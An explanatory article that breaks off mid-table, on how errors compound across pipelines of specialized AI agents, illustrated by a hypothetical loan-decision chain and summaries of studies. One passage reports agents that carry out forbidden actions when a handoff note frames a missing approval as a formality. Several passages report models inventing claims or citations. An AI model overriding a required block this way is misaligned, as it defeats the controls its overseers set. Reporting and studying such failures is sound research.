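# How Errors Compound in Pipelines of Specialized AI Agents, and Where Human Checks Belong

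## Staged agent pipelines and the errors they pass on

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. It acts on its input and returns a result. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". When several agents work in series, each mainly from the output of the one before, they form a pipeline. Each agent's step is a stage, and a handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Automated research tools are often built this way. *Multi Agent*, a documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a planner, a searcher and a writer that run in that order.

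Some systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects what they return. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the one in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The main agent writes the code and sends out subagents to search large bodies of files or look into side questions. The handoffs work much as they do in a straight pipeline. A subagent starts from what the orchestrator wrote, and the orchestrator continues from what the subagent wrote back. A model that rereads and corrects its own draft is still a single agent under the definition in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), because everything happens in one loop with access to the whole history.

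In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker applies to a bank for a $2 million loan, and four agents prepare the decision. The retriever collects documents about the company, and the summarizer condenses them to a page. The analyst uses that page to estimate whether the company can repay, and the writer turns the estimate into a recommendation. A human loan officer reads the recommendation and decides. One of the documents is a filing that says revenue "may have fallen about 8%, unaudited", which means no outside accountant has checked the figure yet. The filing also mentions a new three-year contract with a hotel chain and a second workshop. Each agent sees only what the previous one passed on, so neither the analyst nor any later stage has the filing.

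### Why builders divide the work

The usual reason to split the bank's job among several agents is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and its recall gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic traces this partly to the design of the models, which relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. A subagent gets a clean window. It may work through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it read 50,000 and returned 1,500, the orchestrator would receive 3% of the volume. Writing about Anthropic's own research system in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison said its key benefit was that separate windows let it process far more material than the 200,000 tokens that one could hold.

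Specialization is another reason. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer-support service with different agents for order status, refunds and common questions. Each agent needs only short instructions and a few tools, which matters because Anthropic counts overgrown tool sets among the most common causes of failure it sees. Separate agents can also work at the same time. For example, one can check software for security flaws while another looks at its tests.

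According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, everything an agent reads stays in its context window, slows its responses and adds to the bill, so sending side tasks to other agents keeps the main session light. The total cost may still rise. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that systems of several agents use 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Whether dividing work among agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and computing budgets equal. Relative to a single agent, team performance ranged from 80.8% better on a financial reasoning task to 70% worse on a sequential planning task. The 80.8% gain may not carry over to the bank, because it came from a team with a central orchestrator and the bank has a one-way chain. UK AISI advises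 developers to build a simple single agent first and measure more elaborate designs against it, since these often do no better.

### What crosses a handoff

A single agent keeps its full history, but a team has to condense that history into messages, which contain mostly finished work. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, list the usual contents: a piece of text, a value in a data field, a search query, a retrieved passage, or a tool call (an instruction to run a program with particular settings). The messages usually leave out the source documents, the alternatives the agent considered and dropped, and how uncertain it was.

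The bank example illustrates their argument about doubt. Suppose the retriever finds two versions of the filing, cannot tell which is current, and picks one on odds of 51 to 49. The summarizer receives the same single document it would have received had the odds been 99 to 1. Because many different states of uncertainty lead to the same output, the next stage cannot infer from the output how uncertain the previous stage was. It can still detect later that something looks off, but it is then guessing at uncertainty that was already present at an earlier stage. Shi and colleagues add that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, since the next agent treats what it receives as a premise and builds on it. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called the human version uncertainty absorption.

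None of this is inevitable. OpenAI uses "handoff" more narrowly, for a transfer in which the new agent takes over the conversation. By default, that agent sees the entire history, though the developer can filter it. UK AISI offers the same arrangement, as well as one in which an agent works as a tool for another and sees only a single string of text. Sometimes the separation is deliberate. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is a standard that lets agents from different makers cooperate without access to each other's internal state. Even a complete history contains only what the earlier agent wrote down.

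Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much learning is lost through a narrow channel, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain. The gap disappeared when each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, so the loss came from the notes and not from the change of agent itself. Most of the loss arose because each note was based on the last one. The size of the loss may not carry over to a bank, because what the agents had to work out about these games is harder to write down than a figure in a filing.

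Agents can also cause errors by leaving out information they have when they hand off work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build working agents, an orchestrator describes each job to a coding agent in free text. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of a data field that the code needed but never sent it. This is a lower bound, because if the orchestrator sent a detail after the code was written, the omission counted as the coding agent's mistake.

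Sometimes ordinary software loses information before it reaches a model. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) found that the program surrounding their agent for diagnosing computer faults had cut off 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length. Among those truncated results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and the list next to it in 99.3%, solely because of their positions in the text. In another set of runs, 98 of 554 worker agents passed on nothing, so the next stage received the same input as if they had found nothing. At the bank, the summarizer would likewise receive the same input whether there were no lawsuits or the retriever had stopped before searching for them. These figures come from one system with one flaw, though Sehgal and colleagues found similar truncation in two of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed.

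### Four kinds of fault

The summarizer can go wrong about the furniture maker's revenue in four ways.

| Fault | What the summarizer writes | Difference from the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The company has a new three-year contract with a hotel chain." | The fall in revenue is missing |
| Alteration | "Revenue may have fallen about 3%, unaudited." | The figure is wrong |
| Fabrication | "Revenue may have fallen about 8%, unaudited, after a large customer left." | The filing gives no cause |
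| Change of certainty | "Revenue fell 8%." | The claim is the same, but the doubt is gone |

The borders between these types of error are a little blurry, since dropping the word "unaudited" is literally an omission. Here, an error counts as an omission if the whole claim is missing, and as a change of certainty if the claim is still there but sounds firmer or weaker (as in "some reports hint at softer sales"). Writing "Revenue fell 8%" without "unaudited" is a fault even if the audit later confirms the figure, because the filing did not support that much confidence at the time.

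Researchers draw similar distinctions. Liu graded each fact in the games' notes as right, wrong or absent, which separates alteration from omission. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish fabrication, where an agent asserts something it never observed, from cases where it misread or dropped something it had in front of it. The distinctions matter because readers find these errors in different ways. A reader with the filing open can compare an altered figure with the original, or look for the source of an invented cause and find none. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reader has to start from the filing and look for what the summary lacks.

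A summary can therefore mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose the summarizer writes: "The company has signed a three-year contract with a hotel chain and opened a second workshop. Its latest accounts are unaudited." The filing supports all of it. An analyst with only this page would reasonably forecast growth, and a checker reviewing each sentence would pass it. This is an example of distortion, the general term for a change in what a message conveys, whether through omission, emphasis or certainty.

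A handoff can also fail when the note still mentions the awkward fact. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up office tasks in which a required approval was missing. They confirmed that a reviewing agent had noticed the gap, then varied the note passed to the agent carrying out the task. In one example, the note calls the approval a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but requests the forbidden action anyway. The acting agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases when notes deferred responsibility for the gap, and never when they stated the block outright. Sun and colleagues designed the deferring notes to weaken the block, so the 60.8% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show how much a note's framing can matter even when the note mentions the problem. The equivalent at the bank would be a rule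 against lending on unaudited figures that reaches the writer as one item in a list of outstanding paperwork.

### Errors made and errors inherited

Suppose the summarizer writes "Revenue fell 8%". The analyst takes the previous year's revenue of $10 million from the same page, subtracts 8% and bases the repayment estimate on $9.2 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is firmer than the evidence allows because the analyst has inherited an error from the summary. If the analyst then writes that demand for furniture is shrinking, it adds a new error.

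*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing failures in agent systems, distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the steps that inherit it and pass it on, and from the step where it finally shows. It also labels errors that a later step corrected. These roles can be hard to tell apart. In an example from *AgentTrace* (2026), a searcher selects 25 papers on transformers, the design behind most language models. The papers describe improvements to attention, the central mechanism of that design, but the analyzer reports that other methods are replacing it. The synthesizer then writes that the field is moving away from attention, and the writer says that transformers are becoming obsolete. A language model asked to name the root cause picked the synthesizer, which had mostly restated the analyzer's claim. The writer is a mixed case because it inherited the misreading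 and exaggerated it, from "moving away" to "obsolete".

Wang and colleagues describe the same chain of events with three terms from the engineering of reliable computers. A fault is the candidate cause, an error is the resulting wrong state, and a failure is the point where the system does not deliver what it should. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a person who checks only where the symptom appears will usually be looking long after the fault entered.

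The loan officer needs to know where, between the filing and the recommendation, "may have fallen about 8%, unaudited" becomes a confident decision. Since no one has time to reread everything the four agents read, the officer also needs to know where a person should look.

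## When errors multiply, persist or are corrected

If each of n stages is right with probability p, and the recommendation is right only when every stage is, then the recommendation is right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per stage, the bank's four agents would all be right on about 81% of loan applications (0.95⁴), and ten such agents on about 60%. People often cite this arithmetic as a warning about long chains of steps, but small improvements in per-stage accuracy also compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which the chance of a flawless run drops to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 14 stages at 95% per stage and about 69 at 99%.

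The formula makes three strong assumptions: each stage has the same accuracy whatever happened before it, no stage corrects an earlier error, and any single error ruins the result. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration and drop them in their experiments.

Independence matters a lot here. Suppose 5% of applications come with filings so badly scanned that all four agents stumble on them, and the agents make no mistakes on the rest. Each agent is right 95% of the time, and so is the pipeline, because the errors all fall on the same applications. If no two agents ever erred on the same application, the pipeline would be right only 80% of the time. The true figure for four stages could therefore lie anywhere from 80% to 95%, and for ten stages anywhere from 50% to 95%. (Errors that coincide help this total, but they are bad news for anyone who relies on one agent to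 catch another's mistakes.)

Many errors also do little harm. If the summarizer misspells the name of the hotel chain, the repayment estimate probably stays the same.

### Allowing for correction

A more realistic model lets later stages fix things. Let a be the chance that a stage turns a right input into a wrong output, and r the chance that it turns a wrong input into a right output. If the input is wrong with probability w, the output is wrong with probability

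w(1 − r) + (1 − w)a

The first term covers old errors that survive the stage, and the second covers new ones. If a = 5%, r = 20% and the source documents are sound, the chance of a wrong output is 5% after the retriever, 9% after the summarizer, 12% after the analyst and 14% after the writer. Growth slows because there are more errors to fix and fewer right outputs to spoil. The chance levels off at a/(a + r), which is 20% here, where new errors and corrections balance. After n stages the chance of being wrong is a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)ⁿ], and setting r to zero gives back the original formula.

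| Stages | No correction | r = 5% | r = 20% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 20% | 9% |

Correction makes a very large difference to a pipeline of 50 stages and a fairly modest one to a pipeline of four. The long-run share of wrong recommendations depends only on the ratio of a to r, so either halving the error rate or doubling the correction rate lowers it from 20% to 11%. Over four stages, however, halving the error rate leaves 7% of recommendations wrong, while doubling the correction rate leaves 10%. If the two cost the same, a bank with a short pipeline should prefer preventing errors to relying on later agents to catch them.

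The model's weakest assumption is that r is constant. A later stage can correct only the errors its input allows it to notice. If the summary says that revenue rose from $10 million to $12 million and also that it fell 8%, the analyst can see the contradiction. If the summary leaves out the fall, the analyst can't, and r for that error is close to zero. r probably also drops as an error moves through the pipeline and changes form. With r at 20% for the summarizer, 10% for the analyst and 5% for the writer, 16% of recommendations would be wrong instead of 14%.

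### Errors that feed on earlier errors

The model also treats all wrong outputs alike, so it doesn't account for one error making another more likely. Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect with a deliberately simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the language model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They marked a turn as correct if the language model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

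Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but their accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To test whether this decline came from the length of the history or the errors in it, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They tentatively suggest that it happens because language models learn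 to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering ("thinking" models) did not show the effect. They kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect may matter less in pipelines built on such models. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers was a less reliable remedy. It helped some ordinary models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows and their accuracy later collapsed. It did almost nothing for the thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

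Keeping only the most recent turns in the context window also reduced the effect, which is mildly encouraging for pipelines, where each agent starts with a fresh window. A handoff might likewise keep one agent's mistakes from leading to more of the same, but it would not correct a wrong total, so the analyst could still receive "Revenue fell 8%". The experiment had models read what appeared to be their own earlier output, so it does not show how they react to another agent's errors.

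Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates are rough because they come from searching for runs in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, which can also happen for other reasons.

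### Predicting how far an error will travel

Using the same a and r for every stage hides the differences between agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent's response to errors separately and then calculate what the whole system will do. They call this method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

They first run the system twice on the same question, with the same models, prompts and connections, but insert an error into one of the runs, such as a changed date or quantity. Another language model, the observer, then compares what each agent received and produced in the two runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1, separately for factual errors, hallucination (plausible content without a factual basis), unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

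From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate how the inserted error and the changes in earlier agents' messages combine to change each agent's input, and how a change in that input changes the agent's output. The estimates allow for one kind of error leading to another, as when an agent receives a wrong date and invents an event to explain it.

To make a prediction, they measure the change where the error enters, then apply the estimates agent by agent in the order the agents run. They use no further measurements, so each agent's predicted output becomes part of the next agent's predicted input. If agents go back and forth for a fixed number of rounds, each call counts as a separate step.

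The calculation is easy to follow with one score instead of four. Each agent then has a single gain, which is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the change in its input. Suppose the bank's summarizer has a gain of 0.9, the analyst 1.2 and the writer 0.5, and a wrong figure changes the summarizer's input by 0.4.

- The summarizer's output changes by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- The analyst's output changes by 0.36 × 1.2 = 0.43.
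- The writer's output changes by 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.22.

The analyst amplifies the error and the writer reduces it. The gain of the whole chain is 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.54. Because the gains multiply, halving any one of them halves the final change, so the bank could work on whichever agent is cheapest to improve, which may not be the analyst.

If the writer also reads the summary, the error reaches the writer by two routes, and REPA adds their effects. If the direct route counts half as much as the one through the analyst, it contributes 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, and the total change rises to 0.31. REPA does not allow negative weights, so one route cannot cancel another. It can represent a writer who notices that the summary and the analysis disagree only as an agent with smaller gains.

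Yu and colleagues tested this with three models from the Qwen family and six ways of connecting agents, including a sequential chain, a vote and a debate. Most experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested whether REPA could rank the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an inserted error. The average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the effect on the final output directly from the inserted error, ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

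REPA was barely better than the direct regression at predicting the size of the response, with a mean error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test across ten subjects, the ranking for questions about photosynthesis was good (0.82), but the mean error was 0.39. The method therefore looks useful for identifying the most vulnerable designs, but much less useful for predicting how wrong an answer will be.

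Another reason for caution is that the scores measure how much an output changes, not how often the final answer is wrong. The observer also saw a description of the inserted error when it scored these runs. It was instructed not to treat the description as evidence, but it may still have found the errors it expected. Finally, all three models come from one family.

Another result from the same experiments may matter more to the bank. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. The largest model, which was the most accurate without errors, still lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared. An error in the bank's summary is probably closer to the shared case, even though only one agent made it, because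 every later stage depends on the summary.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose where to intervene. To find a faulty agent, they subtracted from each agent's decline the part that its inputs explained, which separates the agent's own errors from those it received from earlier agents. In tests where they had disabled the first agent, this method located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they looked only at how much each agent's own behavior had changed.

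In another test, the researchers gave retrieved documents to one agent that REPA had selected. On average, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points over no retrieval, with 16% more tokens. This also worked better than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow, and it used fewer tokens. It used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the documents to every agent. Compared with giving them to every agent, it was 2 points less accurate with one model, 4 points more accurate with another, and more than 2 points less accurate with the third. Giving documents to one well-chosen agent can therefore improve ordinary answers, but the researchers inserted no errors, so they did not test whether the documents would stop an error already moving through the workflow.

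### Chains that seem to clean up and groups that do not

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made on their own. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent saw the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into small claims and used reference facts and a language model judge to score how poorly each claim was supported.

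In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so errors appeared to diminish, while factual accuracy slipped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes to individual claims help explain how both could happen. In 54.6% of the tracked transitions, the next agent corrected or weakened a hallucinated claim, and in 7.3% it made the claim worse. In another 15.2%, it deleted a claim or corrupted one that had been true. Attempts at correction can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them, raising both a and r.

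Jamshidi and colleagues describe the scores with an equation of the same form as the correction model, in which each agent's score is the previous agent's score multiplied by a fixed number, plus a constant. If that number is below one, the score settles at a steady level however many agents follow.

However, much of the apparent improvement may come from the order of the models rather than from correction. The published averages imply that this order was always the same. LLaMA-3-70B's overall score matches the third agent's score to six decimal places (0.272413), and GPT-5.3's overall score is exactly the average of the first agents' scores in the two-agent and three-agent chains. If GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third, the score could have fallen simply because LLaMA does better on this measure. The chain also had a lower factual accuracy (0.769) than a baseline that answered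 from retrieved documents (0.798).

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a much more pessimistic result in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one false claim and followed it through groups of agents that exchanged messages over several rounds. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

The model resembles those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and a chance δ of dropping it. If an agent reads several others that hold the claim, each has a separate chance of passing it on. When few agents hold the claim, it spreads further if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed messages back through the group. If every agent reads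 three others, ρ is 3.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from how the false claim spread in four layouts. The chance of dropping the claim, δ, was between 0 and 0.025 per round in all four, and by the end between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted it. The decentralized group had the lowest β, at 0.37, so each message was less persuasive, but 98% of its agents still adopted the claim because they had so many chances to hear it.

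The growth condition can never hold in a one-way pipeline, because no message returns to an earlier agent and ρ is therefore zero. A false claim can still reach the end. In the layered layout, the one most like a pipeline, β was 0.92. If that figure applied to each of the bank's three handoffs, a false claim from the retriever would reach the recommendation about 78% of the time (0.92³). This is a rough guide, since β was estimated from groups that talked for several rounds. A β of 0.92 corresponds to an r of about 8% in the earlier model.

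These results conflict less than they appear to, even if some of the improvement that Jamshidi and colleagues found is real. A model can check a statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it usually hasn't learned which software version a particular project needs or what one furniture maker's revenue was last year. For facts specific to a project or company, the correction rate depends mostly on what the handoff contains, and the low estimate seems safer for planning.

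### What the 17.2× and 4.4× figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that centralized coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents in the study failed on 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed every time would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

The figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces, which record what the agents did in each run. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level ratio, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but only one of the four teams falls in that range when the ratio is calculated from the average success rates they report.

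| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized (agents debate) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized (an orchestrator) | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid (an orchestrator and debate) | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, far less than a 17-fold increase. Centralized teams did about as well as a single agent. Decentralized teams had the second-highest trace-level figure and the best success rate.

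Kim and colleagues also tested whether trace-level amplification predicted performance after accounting for other features of the teams and tasks. It did not, either alone (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), which would mean that amplification does more harm on tasks that one agent already handles well. However, this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many predictors at once. The test was also not very sensitive, because the researchers gave each arrangement a single amplification value for all tasks. With only five different values, it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the other differences between the arrangements.

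The "independent" agents work in parallel, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. No agent reads another's work, so an error cannot pass from one to the next as it does at the bank. We can therefore infer very little about pipelines from the 17.2 figure. The study does suggest a coordinator that reads everything can catch some omissions. Agents working alone failed to use previously established information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams.

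The sequential planning task on which teams did up to 70% worse looks more relevant, since each step depends on the last. It comes from PlanCraft, a test based on Minecraft. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time. Hybrid teams, the best kind of team, succeeded 34.6% of the time, which is 39% worse, and teams of independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time.

Kim and colleagues' main explanation is the computing that agents use on messages, rather than errors passing from one agent to another. In one example, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object in three turns. A centralized team assigns one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the first two jobs hardly need doing. The team had no more computing budget than the single agent, so its messages left less for the task. This is a good argument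 against dividing work that one agent can easily do, but weaker evidence about how errors compound when the division makes sense.

### Visible failures and plausible ones

The harm a faulty agent does also depends on whether its failure is detectable. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleMAS, a system in which agents communicate only by publishing findings to a shared store and searching it. In one test, the agents looked for contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. Adding an agent that returned only error messages made almost no difference, and seven healthy agents found 19.4% of the contradictions with or without it.

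Other designs were far more fragile. The score of DeLM, a system in which all agents read one shared context, fell below 1% on the same test when one agent failed. Qi and colleagues suspect that the failure disrupted the step where DeLM divides up the task. On another test, a system that routes everything through a coordinator lost more than half of its score when agents were absent from one step in five.

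A crash would also disrupt the bank's pipeline, because each stage waits for the one before it. But if the retriever returns an error message and everything stops, the loan officer will notice and can run the pipeline again. The danger is greater when the surrounding software hides the failure, as in the system that Sehgal and colleagues examined.

ScaleMAS could ignore the broken agent because it never published anything, but an agent that made plausible errors would publish them. The system accepts a message if its references exist and its explanation states what each one contributed, so it can accept a false conclusion. Search results favor messages that other agents have cited, which usually helps. On a web research task, messages that named a document with real evidence received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named other documents. However, a convincing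 mistake that several agents cited early would also move up the rankings.

Suppose, in the correction model, that each stage at the bank introduces visible and plausible errors at a rate of 2.5% each. Later stages fix 90% of the visible errors they receive but only 5% of the plausible ones. After four stages, 2.7% of recommendations would contain a visible error and 8.9% a plausible one. In a very long pipeline, the visible error rate would stay at 2.7%, while the plausible error rate would rise to 33%.

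## What retrieval and summarization leave out or change

The bank's retriever can cause errors in every later agent just by returning the wrong documents or missing the right ones. The filing about the fall in revenue may be missing from the collection it searches. The retriever may fetch the accounts of another furniture maker with nearly the same name, or an old filing that the company has since replaced. Search tools also tend to return only the best few matches, so if the tool returns ten passages and the one about revenue ranks fourteenth, the summarizer never receives it. In all of these cases the documents look ordinary, and the recommendation would be wrong even if the summarizer summarized them perfectly.

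When the retriever finds nothing, it may invent an answer or report the empty search as a finding, so that "I found no lawsuits" becomes "there are no lawsuits". *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, occasionally made a similar mistake, confusing "no" (research confirms that a treatment brings no benefit) with "no evidence". In another case, it acknowledged that nobody had run a randomized trial of a shoulder-blade operation for people with muscular dystrophy, but still answered "yes" when asked whether the operation improves arm function. An agent that received only the "yes" would lack the explanation needed to notice the problem.

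Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers and allows models to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% at maximum effort in September, down from 92% for its predecessor.

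If two models each answered 60% of questions correctly, the one with a rate of 11% would give wrong answers to about 4% of all questions, and the one with a rate of 51% to about 20%. The benchmark tests what models know without looking anything up, so the bank can't use these figures to estimate how often a retriever with a search tool will invent a document. They are still a reason to test what a retriever does when its search finds nothing.

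Sometimes an agent finds the right paper but can read only the abstract, because many academic papers are behind paywalls. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared one model's judgments of how strong a paper's main result was after it read different parts of the paper. In some fields, the model usually judged the result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covers one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

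### Errors in cited research reports

Most measurements of research agents concern citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects several of these measurements. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported the claim next to them ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These benchmarks check whether a source supports a claim but don't separately check whether the cited web address exists.

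A report can score well on citation accuracy by citing little. If it makes ten claims that need a source and cites good sources for two of them, all its citations are accurate, but its citation recall, the share of those claims that have support, is only 20%. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured citation recall for three open-source research systems and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

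Hirsch and colleagues then looked for the agents responsible. The three systems have a similar design. A searcher condenses what it finds on the web, a researcher writes notes from that material, and an orchestrator writes the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts one chapter at a time. For 20 research questions, they sampled up to ten sentences per agent and had a language model compare each sentence with what that agent had received, so that errors already in an agent's input were not attributed to that agent.

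| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher copies passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher summarizes one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher summarizes several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher writes notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter drafts a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator writes the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Each percentage is the share of sampled outputs with a mistake. Agents that worked on one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than agents that combined several. The model also matters, since TrajectoryKit's small model made many more mistakes than MS-Agent's on essentially the same job. For the bank, this suggests having the summarizer condense the furniture maker's filings one by one, although someone eventually has to combine the summaries.

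A "mistake" here can be a missing citation or an unsupported claim. In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes were claims that its input did not fully support, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Multiplying these percentages by the figures in the table shows that about 56% of the researcher's sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's went beyond their input. The automated judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences, so differences of a few points between agents probably mean little.

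Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the finished reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. The searcher's share is low partly because much of its output never reaches the report, and partly because the trace works backward from the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The shares for the researcher and searcher are therefore more like minimums.

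The method also cannot detect the retrieval failures described above, because a trace that reaches an original document ends there without attributing an error to any agent. An accurate summary of the wrong company's accounts would pass. So would a summary that leaves out the fall in revenue, since the judge only examines sentences an agent wrote. MS-Agent's 0.9% is good evidence that its single-document summaries were accurate, but not that they were complete.

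### Summaries that are broader than their source

Omissions can also make the remaining sentences too broad. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for three kinds of broadening: replacing a result about particular people with a statement about a whole category, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

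One of the abstracts reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This omits the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and makes a general claim about safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee found at least one broad conclusion in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. Most of the newer models they tested produced many more broad conclusions, and the number depended on the instructions the models were given.

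| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
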